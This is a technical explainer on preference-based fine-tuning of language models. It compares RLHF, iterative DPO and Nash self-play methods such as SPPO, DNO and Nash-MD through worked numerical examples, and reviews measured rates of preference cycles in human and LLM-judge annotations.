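When reward gaps are large, the win-probability payoff can lead to behaviour quite different from RLHF's, even if preferences contain no cycles. In the three-response example, suppose y₂ keeps improving until it wins every comparison. RLHF with β = 1 gives it a probability approaching 100%. In the game, its probability rises from 67.5% to no more than 78.7%, because it already beats each of the other two responses more than 80% of the time, so its win rates can rise by less than 20 percentage points.

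The same limit applies with any number of responses. The difference between two average win rates is always less than one, so the game can multiply the reference policy's odds between two responses by at most e^(1/τ), or about 55 when τ is 0.25. Kang gives a corresponding limit for RLHF, but it depends on the size of the largest rewards. The game's limit applies only while the reference policy stays fixed. Methods that replace that policy after every round can shift the odds further, because each round adds to the change.

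The game's weaker response to extreme scores helps when those scores are wrong. Ye and colleagues report that leading reward models typically reach only 70–80% accuracy on preference data, and describe how strong optimization can exploit the errors. Suppose the reference policy produces a garbled answer once in a thousand attempts, and a faulty reward model scores it 10 points above every normal answer. RLHF with β = 1 multiplies its odds by e^10, about 22,000, so the trained model gives it 96% of the time. If a preference model makes the same mistake, the game with τ = 0.25 multiplies the odds by only 7.4, and the garbled answer appears 0.7% of the time.

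But the limit applies equally when an extreme score is correct. Suppose the reference policy gives dangerous advice 5% of the time, and the reward for that advice is correctly 10 points below the reward for a normal answer. RLHF with β = 1 reduces the frequency to about two in a million. The game with τ = 0.25 reduces it only to 0.7%, or one answer in 140. Lowering τ to 0.05 would reduce the dangerous advice about as much as RLHF does, but it would also exaggerate minor preferences. For a reward gap of 0.5, the game would multiply the odds of the preferred answer by 11.6, compared with 1.6 for RLHF.

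A bounded payoff is also less sensitive to errors when one response almost always wins. If a preference model outputs 99.9% for a pair whose true probability is 99%, the win probability is off by 0.009 but the log-odds are off by 2.3. With two responses, that error multiplies the final odds by 1.04 in the win-probability game with τ = 0.25, and by about 10 in the log-odds game with τ = 1. Ye and colleagues avoid infinite payoffs by assuming that the log-odds never exceed a bound B. Their worst-case guarantee on the squared estimation error still weakens roughly in proportion to e^(2B), so it is about 2,000 times looser at B = 6 than at B = 2. Actual errors may grow more slowly.

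None of these effects requires self-play. A developer could instead use the average win rate against the fixed reference policy as the reward, which is also bounded. In the three-response example, this gives probabilities of 0.121, 0.669 and 0.210, each within about 1.3 percentage points of the game's.

The opponent matters more when the policy has become much better than the reference policy. Two responses whose rewards are 5 and 7 points above what the reference policy usually produces beat it 99.3% and 99.9% of the time, a difference of less than 0.6 percentage points. Against a policy that gives only these two responses, their average win rates differ by 38 percentage points. Self-play keeps the comparison on the steep part of the curve, where differences in reward still produce clear differences in win rate.

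A text summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained one model against the fixed reference policy and another by self-play, with the same settings. PaLM 2, a large language model, preferred the first model's summaries to the reference policy's 94% of the time, but preferred the self-play model's summaries to the first model's 79% of the time. The experiment did not isolate saturation from other causes, and PaLM 2's preferences may not follow Bradley-Terry.

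Two loss functions differ in the same way as the payoffs. When Bradley-Terry holds, minimizing the DPO loss shifts the log-odds between two responses by (r(y) − r(y′))/β, as in the log-odds game. The squared loss in identity preference optimization, which Horwitz and colleagues use for their own method, targets a shift of (P(y ≻ π′) − P(y′ ≻ π′))/τ against an opponent π′. If the opponent is the current policy, this target is the equilibrium condition for the win-probability game. Replacing one loss with the other in an experiment therefore changes how strongly training responds to large reward gaps, whether or not the preferences contain cycles.

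### Which payoff the published claims assume

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of preference learning, gives the common description that reward maximization suits preferences a reward can represent, and that the Nash equilibrium becomes the goal when preferences are intransitive. It defines the equilibrium using the win-probability payoff without a KL penalty. Under that definition, the two goals have the same solution if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, but transitivity alone does not guarantee this.

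With a KL penalty, self-play matches reward maximization only for some payoffs. The exact result of Ye and colleagues depends on using the log-odds as the payoff. They note that, under Bradley-Terry, their framework reduces to reward maximization but the one used by Munos and colleagues does not. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* uses the win probability as the payoff, with a KL penalty. Horwitz and colleagues do the same, and they list Nash-MD, INPO, MPO and several other methods as targeting the same expected win rate. It would therefore be a mistake to cite Ye and colleagues as showing that any of these methods reduces exactly to RLHF.

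If the policy is free to give each response any probability, both payoffs raise responses in the same order and differ only in how much they raise them. Munos and colleagues write that reward maximization can conflict with any reasonable form of preference optimization even when Bradley-Terry holds perfectly, but their example depends on restricting the policy.

Using the same letter for the KL coefficient in RLHF and in the game can hide a difference in the strength of the penalty. Vojnović points out that the coefficient in the game is measured against a win rate between 0 and 1. Rewards have no fixed scale. When reward gaps are small, τ = 0.1 in the win-probability game has about the same effect as β = 0.4 in RLHF. An experiment that sets both coefficients to 0.1 therefore lets the RLHF model move much further from the reference policy, and any difference in win rate may come only from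 this weaker penalty.

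## What each algorithm converges to, round by round

The equilibrium formulas describe where ideal training ends, but developers often stop after about three rounds, so the policy they get also depends on how far each round moves it. Let π_t be the policy after t rounds, with π_0 = π_ref. The table gives the result of one exact round, which assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that can assign any probabilities. The formulas omit the constant each must be divided by to make the probabilities sum to one.

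| Method | Policy after one exact round | Where it leads under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, fixed reference | π_ref · exp(r/β) | the RLHF policy, from the first round |
| Iterative DPO, moving reference | π_t · exp(r/β) | the highest-reward response |
| SPPO and exact DNO | π_t · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) | the highest-reward response |
| INPO | π_t^(1−ητ) · π_ref^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) | the equilibrium with a KL penalty |
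| Nash-MD | m_t · exp(η · P(y ≻ m_t)), where m_t ∝ π_t^(1−ητ) · π_ref^(ητ) | the equilibrium with a KL penalty |
| Online IPO | small steps towards π_ref · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) | the equilibrium with a KL penalty |

### Why the number of rounds matters

In iterative DPO, the developer chooses the reference policy for each round. If the reference is always the original checkpoint, every round solved exactly gives the same policy, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Later rounds can improve the data but do not change this solution.

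If the reference is the model from the previous round, the changes accumulate. The first round gives π_1 ∝ π_0 · exp(r/β). The second multiplies that by exp(r/β) again, and after T rounds

π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(T · r(y)/β).

This is the RLHF policy for a coefficient of β/T. Three rounds at β = 0.3 therefore have the same ideal result as one round at β = 0.1.

SPPO and exact DNO use a rule called multiplicative weights, which multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its current win rate. Over T rounds the win rates add up:

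π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(η · [P(y ≻ π_0) + P(y ≻ π_1) + … + P(y ≻ π_{T−1})]).

Under Bradley-Terry, the highest-reward response has the highest win rate in every round, so its lead in cumulative win rate keeps growing. The probability that the policy gives that response therefore approaches 1, as it does under DPO with a moving reference. If the payoff is the log-odds of winning instead of the win probability, the two updates are identical when η = 1/β.

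The earlier wine-stain example, where A, B and C have rewards of log 4, log 2 and 0, shows how similar the paths are. The table gives the probability of the best response, A. When reward gaps are small, a step size of η = 4 has about the same effect as β = 1.

| Rounds | DPO, fixed reference (β = 1) | DPO, moving reference (β = 1) | Multiplicative weights (η = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
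| 1 | 42% | 42% | 39% |
| 2 | 42% | 65% | 61% |
| 3 | 42% | 82% | 78% |
| 10 | 42% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

One extra round is enough to decide which method looks better. Self-play after three rounds beats moving-reference DPO after two rounds 52.8% of the time, while moving-reference DPO after three rounds beats self-play after two rounds 54.8% of the time. The problem is worse when self-play with a moving reference is compared with DPO with a fixed one, because only the self-play policy keeps moving.

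The DPO formulas also assume that each response in a pair is recorded as the winner at the rate its win probability implies. If people prefer A to C 80% of the time, C must be the recorded winner in 20% of those comparisons. A model that always picks the higher-scoring response would record A every time. The DPO loss then has no finite optimum, because it keeps falling as the odds of A over C grow. How far the policy moves would depend on the learning rate and the number of training steps as well as β.

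### When the last round is not the answer

If preferences contain a cycle, multiplicative weights can move away from the equilibrium. For the three groups of shirt owners from earlier, whose majorities form a cycle, the equilibrium gives each response one third of the time. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over the three responses gives

average of log π_{t+1} = average of log π_t + η/2 − log Z,

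because the three win rates always average one half in this example. Z is the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) over the policy's own responses. The exponential function curves upwards, so log Z is greater than η/2 unless all the win rates are equal. The average log-probability therefore falls in every round, which means that the KL divergence of the policy from the even mixture rises. From a start of 20%, 30% and 50%, with η = 4, it goes from 0.070 to 0.079 in the first round. The policy circles the equilibrium and drifts outwards.

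The average of the policies does better. Wu and colleagues use a 1999 result by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire to prove that the average over T rounds approaches an equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty. The gap to that equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the step size does too. Using the average would mean storing every round's model and picking one at random for each response, which takes a lot of resources. Wu and colleagues instead evaluate each round's model separately. Under Bradley-Terry, the difference between the average and the last policy matters less, because the last policy also converges to the best response.

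Exact DNO has the same guarantee for the average, and each round also beats the one before. The new policy maximizes P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t), and leaving π_t unchanged would score one half. It follows that

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

This inequality still holds in the cyclic example, where the policy gets further from equilibrium, so beating the previous round's policy every time is not evidence of convergence.

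### How SPPO approximates the update

SPPO fits the multiplicative-weights update by regression. Taking logarithms of the exact rule gives

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z.

Wu and colleagues estimate the win rate from a handful of sampled responses and replace log Z with the constant η/2. The loss for one response is then

(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2])².

A response that wins more than half the time becomes more likely, and one that wins less than half the time becomes less likely.

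The right constant for log Z depends on the preferences. Wu and colleagues show that η/2 is correct in the limit of many responses if every preference is an independent coin flip. If the responses have a strict order in which the better one always wins, log Z approaches log((e^η − 1)/η) instead. For η = 1 this is about 0.54, close to η/2. For η = 1,000, the value used in their experiments, it is about 993, almost twice the 500 that η/2 gives. They acknowledge this range and justify η/2 by pointing to intransitive preferences.

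An incorrect constant matters in SPPO because it does not cancel in the loss, as it would if the loss only compared pairs. When the constant is too small, the targets imply probabilities that sum to more than 1. The best available fit must then fall short of the targets, most of all for the responses whose probability should rise most. As a result, the odds of good responses over mediocre ones are smaller than under the exact update.

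At η = 1,000, the exact update would multiply the odds between two responses by e^10, or about 22,000, for each percentage point of difference in their average win rates, so a single round would put almost all the probability on the top response. Some targets may also be impossible to reach. A response that wins 80% of the time should become e^300 times as likely, but if its probability is already e^−200, it can grow by a factor of at most e^200. The guarantee doesn't help at this η, because it rests on a lower bound on the average policy's win rate of (1 − e^−η)/(2η), minus a further penalty term. The first term is close to one half when η is small, but only 0.05% when η is 1,000. In practice, SPPO's training stops well before it reaches these targets, so the learning rate and the amount of training again limit how far the policy moves.

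Wu and colleagues also give an argument for SPPO that doesn't depend on equilibria. With one labelled pair, DPO and IPO only widen the gap between the winner and the loser, and they can do this by making both less likely. SPPO has a separate target for each, so the winner's probability should rise and the loser's should fall. Separate targets could make SPPO more effective in practice, but they would be just as useful if preferences followed Bradley-Terry exactly.

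### Methods that keep a KL penalty

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy can stop the outward drift. One way to include it is online mirror descent, which pulls the policy part of the way back to the reference before applying the win rates:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

If the policy stops changing, the powers of π_t cancel, leaving π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ), which is the equilibrium condition for the game with a KL penalty. INPO fits the update using pairs of responses, so the normalizing constant cancels.

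Nash-MD changes the opponent. Instead of comparing responses with those of π_t, it compares them with those of m_t, the policy after the pull towards the reference. Munos and colleagues prove that each exact step then satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²,

where π* is the equilibrium. The first term shrinks the distance by a fixed proportion, while the second allows for an error due to the step size. If η stays constant, the bound levels off at 2η/τ. If η shrinks as 2/(τ(t + 2)), it becomes

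KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

This applies to the last policy, so there is no need to store earlier ones. According to Munos and colleagues, an algorithm that uses the mirror descent update above also converges in its last round, but its speed depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any response. That probability can be tiny for text. For example, a response of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), each with a probability of 10%, has a probability of 10^−200. The bound for Nash-MD does not depend on this smallest probability.

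The bound is still very loose for a training run of a few rounds. With τ = 0.25 it equals 128/(T + 1). In the earlier example with rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is 0.250, so the bound guarantees an improvement on the untrained policy only after more than 500 rounds. Convergence in that example is much faster. The first step has ητ = 1, so the opponent is the reference policy, and the best reply to it is within 0.0006 of the equilibrium in KL divergence. Harder games could need many more steps, but this example shows that the worst-case rate is a poor guide to how many rounds a developer needs.

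The version of Nash-MD that Munos and colleagues ran on language models departs from the theorem in two ways. It builds the opponent one token at a time, which does not give the same distribution as mixing the probabilities of whole responses. It also keeps the weight on the reference policy constant, whereas in the theorem this weight is ητ and shrinks to zero. With a constant weight, the policy can only settle where

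π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ m)/τ),

and m is the mixture of π and π_ref. This is a compromise between the equilibrium and the best reply to the reference policy. In the three-response example those two policies are almost the same, so the compromise hardly matters there.

Online IPO reaches the equilibrium condition through a squared loss. For two responses y and y′ sampled from the current policy, let h be the change in their log-odds relative to the reference policy. The loss is (h − 1/(2τ))² if y wins and (h + 1/(2τ))² if y′ wins. If y wins with probability P, the average loss is lowest at

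h = (P − 1/2)/τ.

Usually no policy can meet this target for every pair, because win probabilities don't add up along a chain of responses the way log-odds do. Minimizing the squared loss then fits the target on average, so that for each response y, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals P(y ≻ π)/τ plus a constant.

Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO's solution is the equilibrium, and that the expected gradient of its loss is the same as in self-play, where the policy improves its payoff against a copy of itself. The gradient calculation treats the sampled responses as fixed data, even though the policy being trained generated them. These results show where online IPO can converge, but not how many rounds it takes. Unlike the DPO loss, IPO's squared loss has a finite target even if the annotator picks the same winner every time.

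### What a refitted reward model can represent

Iterative methods that use a reward model can refit it to fresh samples after each round. Munos and colleagues consider the need to refit a weakness, but they show in Proposition 2 that a refitted reward model contains more information about intransitive preferences than you might expect from a model that gives each response a single score.

Suppose a policy π supplies both responses in every comparison, and let r^π be the Bradley-Terry rewards that best fit the results. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward of a response z is proportional to

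π(z) · [P(z ≻ π) − P_BT(z ≻ π)],

where P_BT is the win rate that the fitted rewards predict. At the best fit the derivative is zero, so the predicted and actual average win rates are equal for every response that π produces. This holds even if the preferences are cyclic.

In the example of the three groups of shirt owners, if the current policy gives A 20%, B 30% and C 50% of the time, their true average win rates against that policy are 46.7%, 55% and 48.3%. The fitted rewards, about −0.07, 0.27 and 0, reproduce all three averages but get individual pairs wrong. For example, they predict that A beats B only 42% of the time, when the true figure is 67%.

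Those averages are exactly what the self-play methods use. The fitted reward r^π(y) rises with P(y ≻ π), so refitting the rewards and playing against oneself rank the responses in the same order. The similarity goes further if the reference policy stays fixed and the process settles, which requires

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r^π(y)/β).

When all average win rates are near one half, r^π(y) is about 4 · P(y ≻ π) plus a constant. The policy is then close to the equilibrium of the preference game with τ = β/4, whether or not the preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

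As β goes to zero, the match with the game becomes exact. Any response that keeps a noticeable share of the probability must have nearly the highest fitted reward, and therefore nearly the highest average win rate. A policy's own responses beat it half the time on average, so the highest win rate must approach one half. In the limit, no response beats the policy more than half the time, which is the definition of an equilibrium without a KL penalty.

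Ordinary iterative RLHF still may not find the equilibrium, because the fitted rewards are correct only for the policy that supplied the data, and a large update makes them out of date. In the example, maximizing the first set of rewards without a KL penalty gives B every time. If enough samples of the other responses remain to refit the model, A has the highest reward in the next round because it beats B. C has the highest reward in the round after that, and then B does again. Smaller updates with a fixed reference can prevent these jumps.

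The proposition also assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can fit any set of scores, and pairs drawn at random from the policy. Many training runs break the last condition by comparing only the best and worst of several samples. Reward-based methods can still respond to cyclic preferences if they refit the reward model often enough as the policy changes, but not if they train it once on a fixed dataset.

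### What the theorems about online DPO establish

Online DPO with a fixed reference refits the reward and trains the policy in one step, because it continually fits its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), to the policy's own samples. Calandriello and colleagues use two theorems to determine whether it has the same solution as online IPO.

Under Bradley-Terry, the RLHF policy is a stationary point of online DPO, meaning the expected gradient there is zero (Theorem F.7). At this policy, DPO predicts every win probability correctly, so the expected gradient is zero whichever policy supplied the pairs. It is the only stationary point among policies that give every response some probability, because the rewards in a Bradley-Terry fit to data covering all the responses are unique up to an added constant. The theorem does not guarantee that training with finite samples reaches this policy.

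By Theorem F.6, when there are only two responses, the solution of online IPO is a stationary point of online DPO only if each response wins half the time. Calandriello and colleagues use the same coefficient in both losses, so the two shifts in log-odds could match only if log(P/(1 − P)) = P − 1/2, which is true only at P = 1/2.

The theorem therefore rules out identical solutions when β and τ are equal, but it does not show that the two methods produce very different policies when the coefficients are tuned separately.

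### How practical DNO becomes iterative DPO

Exact DNO trains on pairs with a soft target. For responses y₁ and y₂, let D be the difference between their average win rates against the current policy, and let w = σ(D). The loss is

−w · log σ(d) − (1 − w) · log σ(−d),

where d is the change in the log-odds of y₁ over y₂ relative to π_t, divided by η. The minimum is at d = D, which gives the multiplicative-weights update.

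DPO uses the same loss with w = 1. In exact DNO, w is at most σ(1), or about 0.73, because two win rates can differ by at most one. It reaches this maximum when y₁ wins every comparison and y₂ loses every comparison. For win rates of 80% and 30%, w is about 0.62.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implements the practical version of DNO and describes three changes that close this gap. The first rescales the win rates. Multiplying D and the KL coefficient 1/η by the same number leaves the target policy unchanged but moves w closer to one. With a factor of 10, the pair with win rates of 80% and 30% has w = σ(5), or 0.993. A pair whose win rates differ by only 5 percentage points still has w = 0.62, so the second change discards pairs with small differences. The third sets w to one for the remaining pairs, which turns the loss into the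 DPO loss with π_t as the reference.

The approximation is good at the start of training and gets worse later. For the pair with w = 0.993, the two losses have nearly equal gradients while d is small. At d = 1, the gradient is −0.262 for DNO and −0.269 for DPO. The DNO loss reaches its minimum at d = 5 and rises beyond that point, while the DPO loss keeps falling, so DPO training continues to increase d.

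The annotation also differs from the theory. In the re-implementation by Tsai and colleagues, a language model rates five samples and one answer from a stronger model on a scale from 0 to 6. A winner normally needs at least 5 points and a lead of at least 2. These ratings stand in for win rates, but because they lie on one scale, the pairs from one set of ratings cannot form the intransitive cycles that motivated the game.

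Tsai and colleagues state that the guarantees of exact DNO do not apply to the practical procedure. The practical procedure is iterative DPO with a moving reference, a particular way of choosing pairs and, in each batch, an answer from a stronger model.

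## Measurements of how often preferences form cycles

The self-play equilibrium can differ from a reward-maximizing policy because its bounded payoff responds less to large reward gaps than RLHF does. Apart from that, the main reason they differ is that preferences can form cycles. The measured frequency of cycles depends on whose preferences are studied and how carefully the study separates cycles from other kinds of inconsistency.

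### Where cycles come from

One person's choices can form a cycle. Suppose someone picks the shorter of two answers unless the longer one is much more accurate. They prefer a short answer to a medium one that is slightly more accurate, and the medium answer to a long one that is slightly more accurate still. But the long answer is much more accurate than the short one, so they prefer it to the short one. Lee and colleagues describe human preferences as cyclic, citing a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Munos and colleagues cite the same paper but treat the question as unsettled.

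A majority can also have cyclic preferences when every individual is consistent, as with the three groups of shirt owners. Munos and colleagues give another example, in which three annotators score three responses:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| y₃ | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, annotators 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and annotators 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁. Each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority, so the votes form a cycle. All three responses have the same average score, so averaging before comparing them would turn the cycle into a three-way tie.

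Finally, a language model that acts as annotator or judge can have cyclic preferences of its own, which need not correspond to any disagreement among people.

### How likely majority cycles are in theory

Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of a majority cycle when every labeler ranks the responses consistently. For three responses, they randomly drew the share of labelers with each of the six possible rankings, with all combinations of shares equally likely. About 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

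With more responses, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain. If at least three labelers each rank n responses at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. For example, three labelers produce a cycle among three given responses in 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or 5.6% of the time. 300 responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, each with an independent chance of forming a cycle, so the probability that no group forms one is (17/18)^100, or 0.3%.

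Choosing rankings uniformly at random implies that no response is better than another. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight λ. A labeler ranks the responses from the top down, picking each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The theorem still holds if all the weights stay between two fixed bounds.

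But under the Luce model, a randomly drawn labeler prefers y to y′ with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y′)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with reward log λ(y). The population's preferences therefore have no cycles, and a reward model could represent them perfectly. The cycles in the theorem appear because a small panel's majorities differ by chance from the population's. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, which match the rewards in the wine-stain example, a panel of three labelers produces a cycle 2.5% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so less than 0.1% of the time.

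The theorem is therefore relevant if the aim is to satisfy the majority of a small, fixed panel, but it is weak evidence that a large population has cyclic preferences. A population divided into groups with opposing rankings, like the three groups of shirt owners, doesn't follow the Luce model and can have cycles no matter how many people vote. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that such cycles occur in real data.

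Without a KL penalty, cycles don't change the equilibrium if there is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of having a Condorcet winner falls slowly towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labelers, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. In their simulations, the favoured response had at most 1.65 times the weight of each of the others, so a labeler would prefer it to any given alternative only 62% of the time. If a response is clearly better, so that each of three labelers has a 99% chance of preferring it to any given alternative, a majority prefers a particular alternative only 0.03% of the time. Against 100 alternatives, the better response is therefore the Condorcet winner at least 97% of the time.

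### Inconsistencies that are not cycles

Random error can produce apparent cycles. If there is a true ranking and each comparison independently agrees with it with probability p, three responses appear to form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). That probability is 3% when the annotator gets 3% of comparisons wrong, 9% when the annotator gets 10% wrong, and 25% when the annotator is guessing. Even preferences that follow Bradley-Terry exactly produce apparent cycles when each pair gets only one label. For the wine-stain responses, this happens 17.8% of the time.

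*Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats most cycles in model-generated preferences as random error and removes them before training. Its guarantees assume that a true ranking exists, and the paper acknowledges that the method may discard valid preferences if real cycles are common. Repeating each comparison helps distinguish real cycles from random error, but it can take many repetitions. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) describes a test in which a judge compares each pair three times. If the judge prefers one response 60% of the time, the majority of three answers still favours the other 35% of the time.

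Position bias, a tendency to favour the response in a particular place in the prompt, can create a cycle or hide one. A judge that always picks the first response produces a cycle if the comparisons are A against B, B against C, and C against A. If the last comparison is A against C, the same judge appears to have a consistent ranking. Averaging the results for each pair over both orders removes this effect.

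Bradley-Terry can also fit badly without a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. It found significant violations in every model and dataset it tested, and concluded that independent random noise around a single ranking could not explain them. This is good evidence that some inconsistencies in language models are systematic. But preferences can violate the condition without forming a cycle, as in the earlier example where A beats C only 60% of the time.

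### Cycles in the verdicts of model judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured preference cycles on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. Two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared responses within four sets of three models, some close in quality and others far apart. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave.

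In their main results, any average between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie, so violations include cases where the judge prefers A to B and B to C but rates A and C as equal. An appendix gives the results without this rule, where a violation is essentially a strict cycle. The table shows the range across the four sets.

| Judge | Violations, counting near-even results as ties | Violations without the tie rule |
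|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | 0.25–2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | 0.25–2.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's high rate in the first column comes mainly from near-ties. On more than 96% of prompts, its preference in at least one comparison changed with the order of the responses, so many of its averages were close to 50%. Random guessing would produce strict cycles 25% of the time, far above either judge's rate in the last column.

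GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate of cycles was 2.9% (23 of 805 prompts), for the three models closest in quality. Only one of these cycles occurred among the 217 prompts where all three of its preferences were the same whichever response came first. The other 22 occurred among the 588 prompts where at least one preference depended on the order. Asking the judge to reason before answering made its preferences less dependent on order but roughly doubled the number of cycles, from 23 to 47. Xu and colleagues attribute non-transitivity to both position bias and the judge's own criteria. The evidence for position bias is much stronger, because one cycle in 217 prompts could easily be an error.

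They also compared the average results of 20 models across all prompts. None of the 1,140 possible sets of three models formed a cycle, but the win rates did not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, its own responses won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. Bradley-Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's responses would also beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but the measured rate was 72%. When the researchers used one randomly ordered comparison per prompt instead of averaging four, a cycle appeared among three models.

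*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports higher rates of cycles, at 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It counts a group of three answers as testable only if the first two comparisons form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. A cycle always passes this filter, but a consistent ranking passes only when the answer that appears in both comparisons ranks in the middle, which happens a third of the time if the answers are compared in an arbitrary order. If the reported rates are shares of testable groups, cycles make up about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all groups.

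Studies define intransitivity differently, so the rates they report are often not comparable. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, counts violations that involve ties and includes groups of more than three responses, which have more chances to contain a violation. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that intransitivity is common, varies by model and task, and is worse for weaker judges. One of the studies it covers also finds more intransitivity between items of similar quality. In self-play, the responses come from the same model and are often about equally good, so rates measured on models far apart in quality may understate how often annotators produce cycles during training.

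### Whether general preference models predict labels better

If cycles were common, a model that can represent them should predict new preference labels better than a reward model. One way to build such a model is to give each response a vector instead of a single score. Lee and colleagues analyse a model of this type. In its simplest version, each response has two numbers, and the comparison of (u, v) with (u′, v′) gives the score

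uv′ − vu′,

which the logistic function turns into a win probability. If v is always 1, the score is u − u′, which is Bradley-Terry with u as the reward. But if three vectors of equal length point 120 degrees apart, each response beats one of the others and loses to the third, forming a cycle.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) compares a vector-based preference model with a Bradley-Terry reward model, both built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it. On datasets of cyclic preferences, the preference model predicted new pairs almost perfectly and was far more accurate than the reward model. The reward model could not have matched it, because it ranks responses, and any ranking gets at least one of the three preferences in a cycle wrong. The experiment shows that a preference model can learn cycles, but not that ordinary preference data contain many.

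The same work compares the two types of model on RewardBench, where each test item has one preferred and one rejected response. A reward model can always rank a single pair correctly, so an advantage over one on this kind of test is not evidence of cycles. It could come from a more flexible model or from better training.

A test would need at least three responses per prompt, with labels for every pair. Even then, the best reward model might be only slightly less accurate than a perfect preference model. If 3% of groups of three responses were cycles in which every annotator agreed on each pair, the reward model would get one of the three comparisons wrong in each cycle, so its accuracy would be 1 percentage point lower. Cycles with narrow majorities would lower its accuracy by even less.

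### How large a cycle must be to matter

Without a KL penalty, a cycle with majorities of only 51% can turn the equilibrium into a mixture of three responses. But this matters little, because a policy that always gives one of those responses loses at most 51% of the time against any other policy.

Quality differences can prevent a cycle from forming. Suppose a cyclic pattern adds 4 percentage points to the win rates of A over B, B over C, and C over A. If A is also better overall, and this adds 5 points to its win rate against both B and C, then A beats B 59% of the time and C 51% of the time. The cycle disappears, and the equilibrium is to always give A.

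A cycle also doesn't give the equilibrium policy a higher win rate against the RLHF policy. Each response in a three-way cycle ties with the equilibrium mixture, so RLHF ties whichever one it chooses. The gain can be much larger when there is no cycle but a reward model still fits the preferences poorly. In the earlier example with five labelers, the equilibrium response beats RLHF's choice 60% of the time.

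A KL penalty reduces the effect of a cycle further. For the three groups of shirt owners, RLHF trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair returns the reference policy. The table compares that policy with the equilibrium of the win-probability game.

| Policy | A | B | C | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Game, τ = 0.25 | 19% | 36% | 45% | 50.4% |
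| Game, τ = 0.05 | 26% | 40% | 33% | 50.6% |

Even this strong cycle gives self-play an advantage of less than 1 percentage point. A policy that always gives B would beat the RLHF policy 55% of the time, so the main benefit of the equilibrium is protection against such an opponent. The overall gain is smaller if only some prompts have cycles. For example, a 60% win rate on 5% of prompts and a tie on the rest gives an overall win rate of 50.5%.

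These calculations apply to direct comparisons between the two policies, but many evaluations compare each policy with a third model's responses. The equilibrium policy doesn't maximize the win rate against a particular opponent, so a cycle could make it look better or worse in those tests.

### Which annotators can express a cycle

A training method can respond to a cycle only if its annotations contain one. The practical version of DNO can't, because it rates every response on a single scale, and scores on one scale can't form a cycle. Even if the scoring model is meant to account for people with different views, it has to combine those views into one number. The scores may change if the annotator rates the responses again in a later round, but that could be random error.

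SPPO gets its annotations from PairRM, a small model that compares two responses at a time. PairRM can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But before each update, SPPO averages each response's win probabilities against the other samples. Within a round, these averages rank the responses as a reward would.

The exact update depends only on each response's average win rate, so averaging discards nothing it needs. A cycle can still affect training by changing the ranking from one round to the next. In the shirt example, after one exact update with η = 4, A's average win rate rises from 46.7% to 48.3%, B's falls from 55% to 54.8%, and C's falls from 48.3% to 46.8%. A and C therefore swap places, which could not happen with a fixed reward.

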